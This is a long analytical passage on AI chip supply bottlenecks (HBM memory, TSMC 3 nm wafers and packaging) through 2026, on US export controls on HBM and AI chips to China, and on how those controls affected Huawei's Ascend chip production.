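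All three suppliers of high-bandwidth memory had effectively sold out. Epoch AI also relays reports that large customers offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix and even for their extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. Such offers are stronger evidence of a shortage than a full order book, because a customer can place a large order and cut it later at little cost, but has no reason to buy equipment for a supplier unless it expects to be short of memory for years.

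Nvidia's inventory was also too small to suggest a surplus of HBM. If half of the GPU-related raw materials it held in January 2026 were HBM, as Epoch AI assumes, it had about $1.4 billion of unused HBM. It bought more than 75% of the $11.2 billion of HBM sold in the last quarter of 2025, or about $650 million a week, so this inventory was roughly two weeks' supply, which is normal for a factory.

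Reuters reported that Nvidia had around 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of 2025, which seems to contradict this. Their 99 million GB of HBM would have been enough for about 340,000 B300s. But Nvidia was probably holding the chips for Chinese customers until the US approved the exports, and it could not remove the memory from the finished packages.

Nvidia does not disclose how many idle logic dies it holds. A growing stockpile would suggest that something other than logic was limiting output. In its model, Epoch AI assumes that about 30% of the unfinished chips in January 2026 were bare logic dies. It based that share on how long testing and cutting normally take, so the figure can't show whether dies were piling up.

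### The shortage of 3 nm wafers

Epoch AI's estimates stop at the end of 2025, just before AI chips moved to the N3 process family. Until then N3 was used mostly for phone and PC processors, while Nvidia's Blackwell used the N5 family. During 2026 Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPU v7, Amazon's Trainium3 and large parts of AMD's MI400 all used N3. Nvidia's new Vera CPU and the switch chips that connect GPUs also used N3, so each AI server needs N3 wafers for more than its AI chips.

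Chiam and colleagues estimated in March 2026 that AI would take just under 60% of N3 output that year and 86% in 2027. These shares include CPUs and networking chips, so they are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's 10%, but the change is still large. They expected TSMC to run its N3 lines at more than 100% of nominal capacity in the second half of 2026 by moving some process steps to other fabs.

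Chiam and colleagues concluded that wafer production had replaced packaging as the main bottleneck, and that TSMC would be unable to fully meet demand for the following two years. TSMC can't add machines because it has no more finished cleanroom space to put them in. They blame TSMC's investment decisions. The AI buildout began in late 2022, but TSMC's capital spending did not pass its previous peak until 2025.

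Until new fabs open, extra wafers have to come from other customers, and phone makers are the largest of them. Chiam and colleagues expected phone makers to cut their orders as sales fell. They calculated how many AI chips this could allow, starting from 437,000 N3 wafers for smartphones in 2026:

| Share of smartphone wafers moved to AI | Wafers | Extra Rubin GPUs | Or extra TPU v7s |
|---|---|---|---|
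| 5% | 22,000 | about 0.1 million | about 0.3 million |
| 25% | 109,000 | about 0.7 million | about 1.5 million |

The Rubin figures work out to six or seven GPUs per wafer, compared with about 20 B300s in the earlier example. The estimate probably includes the N3 wafers for the CPUs and switches that go with the GPUs, and yields on a newer process may be lower.

Even the larger transfer, 109,000 wafers, would add only about 12% to AI's N3 supply in 2026 if TSMC's output stayed at its late-2025 rate. SemiAnalysis estimated N3 output at 385,000 wafers in the last quarter of 2025, and at that rate AI's 60% would be about 920,000 wafers over the year. If output grew, the transfer would add a smaller percentage.

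The extra 0.7 million Rubins would also need about 200 million GB of HBM4, or nearly 5% of the 2026 HBM demand implied by SemiAnalysis's figures. Chiam and colleagues argue that customers would quickly run into the HBM shortage if more logic became available.

### Memory or logic in 2026?

In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues named wafers as the main bottleneck. Two months later, Epoch AI expected the memory bottleneck to last through 2027 and the advanced logic bottleneck to become more serious over the next few years. Both sources expect both shortages, and they disagree mostly about which is bigger.

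Chiam and colleagues described CoWoS packaging as tight but easing. They argued that TSMC was planning its packaging capacity around N3, because packaging lines without wafers would waste money, and that outside packaging companies and Intel's EMIB could take some of the work. Their view is harder to reconcile with a later statement by TSMC's chief executive, who said in July that packaging was limiting customers' growth.

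Both accounts could be right. If TSMC sizes its packaging lines to match the wafers it expects to make, it will have little spare packaging capacity when it makes more wafers than planned. TSMC found extra N3 output during 2026, and customers ordered larger packages and more packaging for CPUs. Such a packaging shortage should end sooner than a wafer shortage, since packaging lines are quicker to add than fabs.

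Customers' behaviour suggests that N3 capacity was still very short in the autumn. Chen reported in September that changes in large customers' orders had led TSMC to reallocate its advanced capacity. Nvidia and Apple still had most of it, but Amazon's chip division had gained more N3 wafers. In October TSMC added a fourth planned N3 fab, probably because it didn't expect the first three to end the shortage.

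Memory prices were the clearest evidence of an HBM shortage. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August, its finance chief, Colette Kress, described "extreme pricing conditions in memory" and said that prices had risen more than Nvidia expected and would go higher in 2027. Nvidia lowered its forecast for gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs. It now expects the margin to fall from 75% in the quarter just ended to 71–72% in the final quarter of its financial year, which ends in January 2027. On the $130 billion of revenue Nvidia expects that quarter, the fall would reduce gross profit by $4–5 billion.

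The higher prices don't prove that memory limited the number of chips, because Nvidia's servers also use a lot of ordinary DRAM, which was also in short supply. But no other input had a comparable effect on Nvidia's costs. TSMC chose to charge N3 customers less than they might have paid, so the wafer shortage affected allocations and delivery times much more than prices.

### How much demand Nvidia could not meet

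Nvidia's forecasts give a rough measure of the total shortage. In August 2026 the company forecast revenue growth of about 70% in its 2028 financial year, which ends in January 2028, and called this "a supply-constrained outlook". Customers' forecasts pointed to 100% growth. Fortune (2026) calculated that 70% growth would bring in $690–700 billion, about $120 billion less than 100% growth would.

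The transcript implies that Nvidia expected to meet 85% of next year's demand. If this year's revenue is 100, it expected to supply 170 next year against demand of 200. *Nvidia demand nearly doubles as supply meets only 70%* (Chen, 2026) incorrectly reported that Nvidia could meet only about 70%. In November, Nvidia raised its growth forecast to 75% (Wheatley, 2026, *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*). If customers' forecasts had not changed, it could then meet about 87% of demand.

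These percentages could be too high or too low. Jensen Huang, who was still chief executive in August, said growth without supply limits would be "a lot higher", which might mean more than 100%. Some of the forecast growth comes from price increases that take effect in early 2027, so the number of chips will probably grow by less than 75%.

Customers' forecasts may overstate demand, because they are not orders and customers have a reason to ask for more than they need in a shortage. Kress told analysts that the five largest cloud companies would raise their capital spending from nearly $800 billion in 2026 to $1.3 trillion in 2027, an increase of a little over 60%. These companies account for about half of Nvidia's data centre revenue. For total demand for Nvidia's products to double, they would have to give Nvidia a larger share of their spending, or its other customers would have to much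 more than double their purchases. Nvidia says its other business is growing by 100% a year, which would not be enough on its own.

On the August call, one analyst asked Huang for the key constraint behind the gap, and he talked mostly about demand and planning. Another asked him to rank data centre space, memory and wafers, and he answered that "our entire supply chain is challenged". He had said much the same in November 2025, when, according to VectorShift, he called power, financing, memory and foundry capacity all constraints that planning could solve. Huang had good reason to avoid naming one, because Nvidia was negotiating with all of these suppliers and any company he identified as the bottleneck could have asked for a higher price.

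Kress said in August that Nvidia was confident in its forecast because of its supply commitments, the largest parts of which fell within three years. By November, its commitments were $390 billion, or $540 billion counting those to suppliers and customers together, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). If most of the $390 billion is for supplies, it would cover about two years of production costs at Nvidia's forecast revenue. This is strong evidence that Nvidia expects supply to stay short, since it would not take on so large a risk if it could buy parts freely.

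The partners that Nvidia named in its November announcement of new supply agreements make wafers, packages, substrates and servers, but none makes HBM. Kress had said in August that Nvidia was working with all three memory suppliers to add capacity, so the absence of HBM makers doesn't mean that Nvidia had enough memory. A likelier explanation is that spending more on packaging and substrates can still raise output before 2028, while new memory and N3 factories take too long.

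### Verdicts by date

The table gives the input that most likely limited AI chip output in each period. The likelihoods are rough judgements and do not come from Epoch AI's model.

| Period | Most likely limit | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Packaging | 85% |
| January–September 2024 | Packaging | 75% |
| October 2024–March 2025 | Packaging | 85% |
| April–June 2025 | Memory, or CoWoS-L for Blackwell | too close to call |
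| July–December 2025 | Memory | 80% |
| January–June 2026 | N3 logic and memory together | 65% |
| July–November 2026 | N3 logic and memory, with packaging also short | 55% |

The lower figure for early 2024 reflects the large share of HBM that went to buyers other than the four designers, including Chinese companies. The designers might have wanted more of that HBM. The main alternative for late 2025 is CoWoS-L, which could have held back Blackwell even though total packaging capacity was not full.

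For the second half of 2026, most of the uncertainty is about whether packaging limited output along with the other two inputs. TSMC's July statement is direct evidence that it did. But TSMC can relieve a packaging shortage within a year or so, which makes the shortage less likely to have lasted through the whole period.

N3 logic and memory also limit output in different ways. A designer can't make a Rubin with fewer logic dies, so a shortage of N3 wafers directly reduces the number of chips. A memory shortage can lead to fewer chips or to chips with less or slower memory. Nvidia lowered Rubin's published memory bandwidth in October and is reportedly testing versions of Rubin Ultra with less HBM than planned. If designers keep making that choice, the memory shortage will lower each chip's performance, and counts of finished chips will make logic look like the only bottleneck.

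## The US export rules on HBM

Chinese companies bought large amounts of HBM in late 2024 because they expected to lose access to it. On 2 December, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, announced that HBM going to China would need a licence. The legal text is *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

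Earlier rules, starting in October 2022, covered finished AI chips and the machines that make advanced chips. A Chinese company that designed its own AI chip could still buy HBM abroad and attach it to its own logic die. The December rule extended the controls to HBM sold as a separate part.

### Which memory needs a licence

The test is memory bandwidth density:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth of the stack (GB/s) ÷ area of the stack (mm²)

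The US export rules control memory with a bandwidth density above 2 GB/s per square millimetre. An HBM3 stack moves 819 GB/s and measures about 11 mm on each side, or 121 mm², so its bandwidth density is about 6.8 GB/s per square millimetre.

| Memory | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Approximate area (mm²) | Density | Under the control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDDR7 chip (graphics cards) | 112 | 168 | 0.7 | no |
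| HBM2 | 256 | 92 | 2.8 | yes |
| HBM2E | 461 | 110 | 4.2 | yes |
| HBM3 | 819 | 121 | 6.8 | yes |
| HBM3E | 1,200 | 121 | 9.9 | yes |
| HBM4 at the JEDEC speed | 2,048 | 150 | 13.7 | yes |

The areas are approximate, and The Next Platform's *US Curbs HBM Exports To China* noted at the time that outsiders did not know which ones applied. Small errors would not change the result, because an HBM3 stack would have to cover more than 410 mm², over three times its actual area, to fall below the threshold. BIS states that every HBM stack then in production was above it.

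BIS limited bandwidth density instead of bandwidth per stack so that suppliers could not avoid the rule by making smaller stacks. If the limit were 400 GB/s per stack, a supplier could replace one HBM3 stack with four quarter-size stacks at 205 GB/s each. Their density would still be 6.8 GB/s per mm². The rule also covers any DRAM above the threshold, whether or not it follows JEDEC's HBM standard. Capacity doesn't affect the test, so 8-high and 12-high stacks of the same speed are treated the same.

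### Buyers, destinations and dates

The licence requirement applies to Macau and to countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. It also applies to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent there, wherever the memory is going. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore needs a licence.

BIS normally approves applications for sites in China owned by companies from other countries, such as a Korean packaging plant, and normally refuses the rest.

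Most HBM comes from South Korea, so a rule covering only exports from the United States would have achieved little. BIS uses a foreign direct product rule, which treats goods made abroad with US technology, software or tools as American for export purposes. Samsung and SK Hynix both rely on machines from American companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research. BIS considers such tools so common that exporters should presume every integrated circuit was made with at least one. HBM that SK Hynix makes in Korea therefore needs a US licence to be shipped to Shanghai.

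The rule took effect on the day BIS announced it, but exporters had until 31 December 2024 to comply with the HBM part. Shipments already on their way on 6 January 2025 could still be delivered until 3 February, nine weeks after the announcement.

### The exception for slower memory

Suppliers can send some HBM to China without applying for a licence if its density is below 3.3 and they meet strict conditions. The Next Platform described 3.3 as the limit for exports to China, but it is only the ceiling for this licence exception.

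Of the HBM in the table, only HBM2 qualifies. A faster version of HBM2, at 307 GB/s, narrowly fails with a density of 3.34. A stack the size of HBM3 would have to run below 400 GB/s to qualify, less than half HBM3's normal speed.

BIS's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* requires the exporter to have its headquarters in the United States or one of a group of allied countries, which includes South Korea. The company that designed the chip must buy the memory directly, without a distributor, and the exporter must ship it straight to the packaging site. That site cannot be a Chinese facility that also makes advanced chips. The finished chip must fall below the thresholds for AI chips.

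The next step depends on who owns the packaging site. An American or allied packager only has to confirm in writing that it packaged the memory and sent the chips to their designer. Any other packager must return the chips to the exporter, who counts the stacks inside them. If the exporter sent 10,000 stacks and more than 100 are missing, for example, it cannot pass on the chips or send more memory until it has explained the difference. If it can't explain it, it must report to BIS within 60 days. BIS expected about ten such reports a year.

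BIS also created a temporary licence, set to run until 31 December 2026, that allows some HBM to go into products that raise little concern about AI, such as consumer electronics.

### Memory attached to a logic die

The HBM rule does not apply to a package that contains both HBM and logic if its main function is processing. BIS instead applies the rules for finished chips, which it considers already address the risk. The base die at the bottom of an HBM stack contains logic circuits but doesn't count as a processor, so suppliers cannot use it to avoid the HBM rule.

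The rules for finished chips use a measure of arithmetic speed called total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 scores 989 × 16, or 15,824. The H20 scores 148 × 16, or 2,368, just below the 2,400 threshold that would have applied to a chip with its die size in 2024.

This left two gaps. The first was the H20. In early 2025 Samsung could not send six loose HBM3 stacks to a Chinese chip designer, but Nvidia could send six stacks attached to an H20. The Chinese buyer still got the memory bandwidth, although it could not use the H20's memory to build its own chips.

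The second gap is that companies can export HBM in packages built mainly to carry it. A company could put HBM beside a cheap logic die, export the package legally because its TPP is low, and leave the buyer to remove the stacks. Hardened resin normally prevents this, so the packager would have to omit the resin and use solder that comes apart easily. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* reports that Chinese companies continued to acquire HBM through loopholes in the year after the rule.

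The definition of density may leave a third gap. For a stack inside a package, BIS divides bandwidth by the area of the package, so a literal reading would exempt an HBM3 stack in a memory-only package more than about 20 mm on each side. BIS would probably treat an oversized package as evasion, but the text does not limit package size.

### Controls on making HBM in China

A ban on imported HBM would have little lasting effect if Chinese companies could easily make their own. The same rule therefore tightened controls on memory factories and their equipment.

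BIS already required licences for equipment going to Chinese factories that make advanced chips, but its definition of advanced DRAM depended on how small the memory cells were (18 nm or less by one measure). A factory could stack less advanced dies into HBM without meeting that definition. The December rule instead counted memory as advanced if its cell area was below 0.0019 square micrometres or its density was above 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. For a stack, the density calculation adds up the capacity of all the layers. A single 16-gigabit die of 121 mm² has a density of 0.13, below the limit, but eight of them in an HBM3 stack reach 1.06. In January 2025 BIS amended the December rule, tightening both figures and adding a third test for dies with more than 3,000 through-silicon vias.

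The equipment controls cover machines that can etch the holes for these vias at least ten times as deep as they are wide, at more than 7 micrometres a minute and with less than 2% variation. A via 5 micrometres wide and 50 deep just meets the depth requirement, and a machine at the minimum speed would take about seven minutes to etch it. Another control covers the machines that etch the back of the wafer to expose the copper.

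BIS normally refuses licenses to export equipment to advanced chip factories in China, but it considers via etchers for other factories case by case, since makers of older chips also use vias. By BIS's count, the whole package controls 24 new types of tool. They include machines for etching the deep, narrow capacitors in DRAM cells, but not the machines that bond the dies into a stack. Chinese companies could therefore still buy bonding machines unless another rule applied, such as the restrictions on buyers on the Entity List, the US government's list of restricted companies. AI Frontiers reports that Chinese companies continued to buy tools for developing HBM.

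### Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea

BIS's rules for equipment also cover machines made abroad, but they exempt exports from certain countries whose governments can control the equipment themselves. Japan and the Netherlands, the most important makers of chip tools outside the United States, are among these countries. A Japanese company can ship a via etcher from Japan to China without an American licence, although it may need a Japanese one.

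In *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024), a memo written the day after the announcement, the consultancy The Asia Group expected Japan and the Netherlands to announce their own controls within weeks in exchange for the exemption. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* likewise describes the exemptions as a reward for countries that align their rules with Washington's. In January 2025 the Dutch government announced wider controls on measuring and inspection equipment, and Japan's additional controls took effect in May. Both governments presented the measures as their own national security decisions.

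South Korea was not on the list of countries exempt from the equipment controls, although a country can also qualify by adopting equivalent controls. The HBM rule had no country exemption, so South Korea, which had the most to lose from it, could not replace it with its own controls. According to press reports, its trade ministry said the rule could affect Korean HBM producers somewhat, but that they could limit the damage by switching to exports the rule still allowed. That was optimistic, because the exception covered only memory as slow as HBM2.

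### The reasons and the objections

BIS gave two reasons for controlling HBM. Large AI models, which need high memory bandwidth to run at scale, could help with military intelligence, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and the development of weapons of mass destruction. China's own AI chips also depended on imported HBM, so restricting it would slow China's efforts to make advanced chips at home. The second reason explains why BIS treated loose HBM more strictly than the HBM in Nvidia's H20. Both add to China's computing power, but loose HBM also helps its chip industry.

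One objection was that the government had given Chinese companies time to stockpile. BIS said it delayed the compliance dates because companies needed time to classify their products and adjust. The four weeks between announcement and compliance probably mattered less than the months before. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Chinese technology companies were already stocking up on Samsung's HBM because they expected restrictions. HBM takes months to make, so a buyer who first ordered in December could get little more than what suppliers had in stock. Publishing the rule in the summer, or keeping the plan quiet, would have cut the stockpile more than an immediate compliance date in December.

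Another objection was the cost to Korean companies, especially Samsung. Reuters put China's share of Samsung's HBM revenue at about 30% in the first half of 2024. SK Hynix sold most of its HBM to Nvidia, so it had less to lose. The Next Platform argued that Nvidia, AMD and other designers would benefit because they could buy the memory that China couldn't.

Samsung needed time to replace its HBM sales to China. World HBM sales dipped in early 2025, while Samsung's newest HBM3E was still failing Nvidia's tests. Samsung could not simply sell Nvidia the older HBM that Chinese customers had been buying. All three suppliers effectively sold out later in 2025, so the cost to Samsung was probably temporary.

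Critics also argued that the rule would help Chinese memory makers by leaving Chinese chip designers with no other supplier. Designers who could once buy Samsung's HBM now have more reason to accept worse and more expensive stacks from CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker. BIS has in effect replied that China had been pursuing an independent chip industry for decades and would have continued anyway.

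Both points can be true, and the outcome depends mostly on whether Chinese companies can buy the equipment. The import ban gives them a protected market in which to learn, but the extra demand helps them much less if they can't get the tools. The lack of a control on bonding machines is therefore important, as is BIS's decision not to add CXMT to the Entity List in December 2024, when it added 140 other organisations.

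China retaliated by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States and restricting exports of graphite, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2024). Some specialised chips use gallium and germanium, but HBM uses little of either, so the ban did not directly threaten the HBM supply.

### Memory bandwidth as a test for finished chips

BIS justified its controls on HBM by citing the importance of memory bandwidth, but in early 2025 its rules for finished chips still did not limit bandwidth, so the H20 remained legal to export.

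On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its speed of communication with other chips, or a combination of the two. The government imposed the requirement by letter, not through a published rule, and the public learned of it from Nvidia's filing to investors. The government said it was worried that the chips could end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

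The policy soon loosened. In July 2025 Nvidia said the government had assured the company that it would grant licences for the H20, and in December President Trump said he would allow sales of the much faster H200. BIS set out the new terms in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on 15 January. BIS now considers applications case by case, instead of normally refusing them, if a chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s.

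| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Within both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | yes |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,824 | 3,350 | yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,824 | 4,800 | yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | yes |
| Nvidia B300 | over 21,000 | 8,000 | no |

BIS names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips within the limits, which appear to have been set just above the MI325X. Chips within the limits must still meet other conditions. For example, exports of a product to China may not exceed half the volume that goes to American customers, and the exporter must show that the sales won't take production capacity away from those customers.

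The bandwidth limit prevents Nvidia from designing another chip like the H20, with modest processing power and the latest memory. A chip could carry at most five HBM3E stacks at full speed (6,000 GB/s) or three HBM4 stacks at the JEDEC speed (6,144 GB/s), while Rubin has eight HBM4 stacks. Even so, the limit is more than 60% above the H20's bandwidth, which the government had nine months earlier considered dangerous enough to require a licence.

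The two sets of rules now treat the same memory differently. A Chinese company that wants to buy loose HBM3E can expect a refusal, while one that wants 141 GB of it attached to an H200 gets a case-by-case review. This difference makes much more sense if the main aim is to hold back China's chip industry than if it is to limit the computing power available for Chinese AI models.

### The rules in December 2026

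| What the company wants to export | Test that uses memory | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| HBM sold separately | density above 2 GB/s per mm² | licence needed, normally refused to Chinese buyers |
| Slower HBM for less powerful chips | density between 2 and 3.3 | no licence application if it meets the conditions |
| Finished chips up to about the level of the MI325X | total bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s | case by case |
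| Faster finished chips | total bandwidth of 6,500 GB/s or more | normally refused |
| AI chips for data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies | none | case by case above a TPP threshold |

The last row comes from BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export. A Chinese company could therefore use chips in a third country even if it could not legally import them.

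Exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s) to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the threshold also applies to data centres that work together as a unit, so an operator cannot avoid it by dividing the chips between sites.

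The November rule measures only arithmetic performance. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100 but 43% more memory bandwidth, so a data centre with 750 H200s can generate much more text for Chinese customers than one with 750 H100s, yet both stay below the threshold. The data centre control also leaves out HBM not yet packaged with a processor, which makes sense because that memory goes to packaging plants rather than data centres.

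The rule also requires a licence to export AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil unless the buyer is an American company, because BIS sees a high risk that buyers there will pass chips on to China. Contract chipmakers and packagers also have fewer ways to show that a customer's advanced logic chip is not an AI chip, which could make it harder for a Chinese designer to have chips made and joined to HBM abroad. This requirement probably does less to restrict packages built around a cheap logic die, since it applies to advanced logic.

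BIS also confirmed in guidance from May that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies still need licences for advanced chips (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, and BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January.

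On Nvidia's earnings call on 17 November, the day after BIS released the text, the company's chairman announced a new board committee to oversee national security and export controls. EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return* (2026) reported that Colette Kress told investors on 1 December that demand still exceeded supply despite the new controls. Nvidia's revenue forecast for the current quarter includes no sales of data centre chips to China, so the company is not counting on the January terms to produce H200 sales soon.

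## What the HBM rules did to Chinese AI chip production

China is the closest thing to a test of whether HBM limits AI chip production. From the start of 2025, its chip designers could no longer legally import the memory they had been using, while their supply of logic dies kept growing. If memory limits output, Chinese production should have stalled once stockpiles ran down. The test is imperfect because the US also restricted logic and Nvidia's chips, and Beijing was pushing companies to buy Chinese products.

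Huawei accounts for about 80% of the computing power of China's domestic AI chips. Its Ascend 910B has one logic die and four 16 GB stacks of HBM2E. The 910C has two dies and eight stacks. Some of Huawei's logic dies, and some of the HBM that reached China after 2024, were supplied in violation of US rules, and estimates of the amounts are very uncertain.

### The stockpile

Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that Samsung shipped 7 million HBM stacks to China in the four weeks between the rule's announcement and its compliance date. Epoch AI estimates that the stacks were worth $1.3–1.7 billion.

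Sales data show the same spike. HBM sales that Epoch AI could not attribute to the four big US designers rose from roughly $1.7 billion in the third quarter of 2024 to $2.65 billion in the fourth (36% of the market), then fell to $940 million (15%). Samsung's December shipments would account for between half and two thirds of the $2.65 billion.

Seven million stacks are enough for 1.75 million 910Bs, which use four stacks each, or 875,000 910Cs, which use eight.

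Including the December purchases, Patel and colleagues count 11.4 million stacks from Samsung and 13 million from all suppliers, which they convert to 1.6 million Huawei 910C chips. AI Frontiers gives the same overall figures, probably from the same data. The conversion assumes that every package works. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of Huawei's packages work and AI Frontiers assumes 70%, which would reduce the total to between 1.1 and 1.3 million chips.

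Samsung had probably made most of the December stacks before the announcement, but the four-week grace period let it deliver them. If Huawei received 80% of them and 80% of its packages worked, it got enough memory in those weeks for about 560,000 910Cs. If the rules had required immediate compliance, the stockpile would have been about half as large.

### When the stockpile runs out

Epoch AI's 2026 analysis of Huawei estimates how much memory was left at the start of the year:

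| Step | HBM (million GB) |
|---|---|
| 13 million stacks of 16 GB | 208 |
| Huawei's share, at 80% | 166 |
| Used in 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs up to the end of 2025, including failed packages | 122 |
| Left for 2026 | 45 |

The remaining 45 million GB would be enough for about 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use it all in 2026. Patel and colleagues had expected China to run short of foreign HBM by the end of 2025. The difference depends mainly on how many packages failed and how much of the stockpile went to companies other than Huawei, which outsiders can't observe.

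### Dies and memory compared

Huawei also had a stock of logic dies. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* reported that TSMC had provided 2.9 million, enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. SMIC, Huawei's main Chinese supplier of logic dies, makes them on a 7 nm-class process.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascends that the logic dies would allow (Patel and colleagues) | 1.2 million | over 5 million |
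| Ascends they expected, given the memory | 805,000 | about 300,000 |
| Epoch AI's later estimate of output | 800,000 | 1.5 million, half of them without HBM |

Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei made 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly 910Bs. The chips made in 2024 and 2025 together contain about 2 million dies, or 2.5 million counting those lost in failed packages. Dies from TSMC alone would have been enough, so the supply of logic dies probably did not limit Huawei's production in 2025.

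It is less clear that memory limited Huawei's output. According to Epoch AI's figures, Huawei ended the year with unused stacks, which a company strictly limited by memory would not have. Huawei may have been rationing a stock it could not replace, or its packaging lines may have been too slow to use the memory sooner. But even if it had used every stack, it would have made about 1.1 million Ascends, slightly fewer than the logic dies allowed. China's negotiators also seemed to regard memory as the main problem. Patel and colleagues report that they asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM and did not ask for more access to TSMC or to lithography machines.

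The evidence is much stronger for 2026. Making the 1.5 million Ascends that Epoch AI estimates would take about 7,000 SMIC wafers a month if 40% of dies and 80% of packages worked. Patel and colleagues conservatively expected SMIC to have capacity for 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below. SMIC also has to make phone processors and other companies' AI chips, but it could have made several times as many Ascend dies if Huawei had had enough memory to go with them.

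Memory was perhaps 60% likely to be the main limit on Ascend output in 2025 and 90% likely in 2026. These are rough judgements.

### Huawei's chips without HBM

Huawei nearly doubled its Ascend output in 2026, Epoch AI estimates, by designing a chip that doesn't need HBM. Its new Ascend 950 comes in two versions with the same logic dies, the 950PR for reading prompts and the 950DT for generating text and training.

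| Chip | Estimated 2026 output | Memory | Bandwidth per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | slower DRAM, probably from CXMT | 1.6 TB/s |
| 910C | 430,000 | the stockpile and other foreign HBM | 3.2 TB/s |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 4 TB/s |
| 950DT | 80,000 | other foreign HBM | 4 TB/s |

Huawei says that both versions use HBM of its own design, called HiBL 1.0 in the 950PR and HiZQ 2.0 in the 950DT. Huawei has not said who makes the memory or how, as Reuters noted in September. Epoch AI doubts that HiBL is HBM in the usual sense. A purported photograph of the 950PR shows the memory too far from the logic dies to be HBM, and its bandwidth is closer to that of LPDDR, the DRAM used in phones. CXMT could already make LPDDR in large volumes in early 2026.

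The 950PR has to do about 625 operations per byte of memory traffic to keep its arithmetic units busy, compared with 250 for the 950DT. Reading a long prompt can meet the 950PR's requirement but generating text can't, so Huawei saves its scarce HBM for the chips that generate text.

On these estimates, production of Huawei's Ascend chips with HBM fell from about 800,000 in 2025 to 750,000 in 2026, but their combined memory bandwidth rose by about 14% because the newer chips are faster. The 14% figure is probably too high, since Huawei promised the 950DT only for the last quarter of 2026 and CXMT's HBM has been late. If half of the 950DTs with Chinese HBM slipped into 2027, the combined bandwidth would fall by about 7%.

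Prices also rose. Reuters reported in September that Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT card, 20–50% more than two months earlier. Epoch AI had assumed a price of about $20,000, which would have given the 950DT the same memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300. At the new price, it offers about half as much.

HBM doesn't explain all of the increase. The price of the 950PR rose by about a third over the year, even though the chip contains no HBM, if Epoch AI is right. The worldwide shortage of ordinary DRAM and strong demand for Chinese chips must have contributed.

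Other chip designers also faced shortages. According to Reuters, Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX raised their prices too, and Iluvatar gave ByteDance chips it had set aside for its own use. Popa (2026) noted in *CXMT to start AI memory production* that Cambricon's latest sales had missed expectations as chip supply tightened. TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026) cites a report that the AI company DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs at one data centre, half of Epoch AI's estimate for the whole year.

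### CXMT's HBM

CXMT earns about 10% of the world's DRAM revenue but has made little HBM. It began with HBM2, which South Korean companies first produced in 2016. It then planned to move to HBM3, but Wccftech's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* reported a delay to the second half of 2026. At the end of August, Yim of Reuters relayed a report that CXMT was making small quantities of HBM3E, that Cambricon and Alibaba's chip unit T-Head were testing it, and that CXMT planned to expand production in 2027.

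Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) gave the first details on 28 October, citing two unnamed people. CXMT expected to start limited production within two months. Its HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3, and only 20–30% of it worked, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix. It will probably cost more than foreign HBM3E.

At a 25% yield, CXMT needs 2.8 times as many wafers for each good stack as it would at 70%. But yields can improve quickly from a low level. If all the losses came from stacking eight dies, a 25% yield would mean each layer succeeds 84% of the time, and raising that to 90% would bring the yield to 43%. CXMT has sent customers a second version with changes meant to improve the yield.

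Memory speed may be a problem for Huawei. The 950DT reportedly has four stacks, so each must supply 1 TB/s to reach the advertised 4 TB/s. Four stacks at HBM3's speed would supply about 3.3 TB/s. According to Wccftech, the Chinese packaging company JCET has shown a design that aims for 960 GB/s per stack, just short of the 1 TB/s needed.

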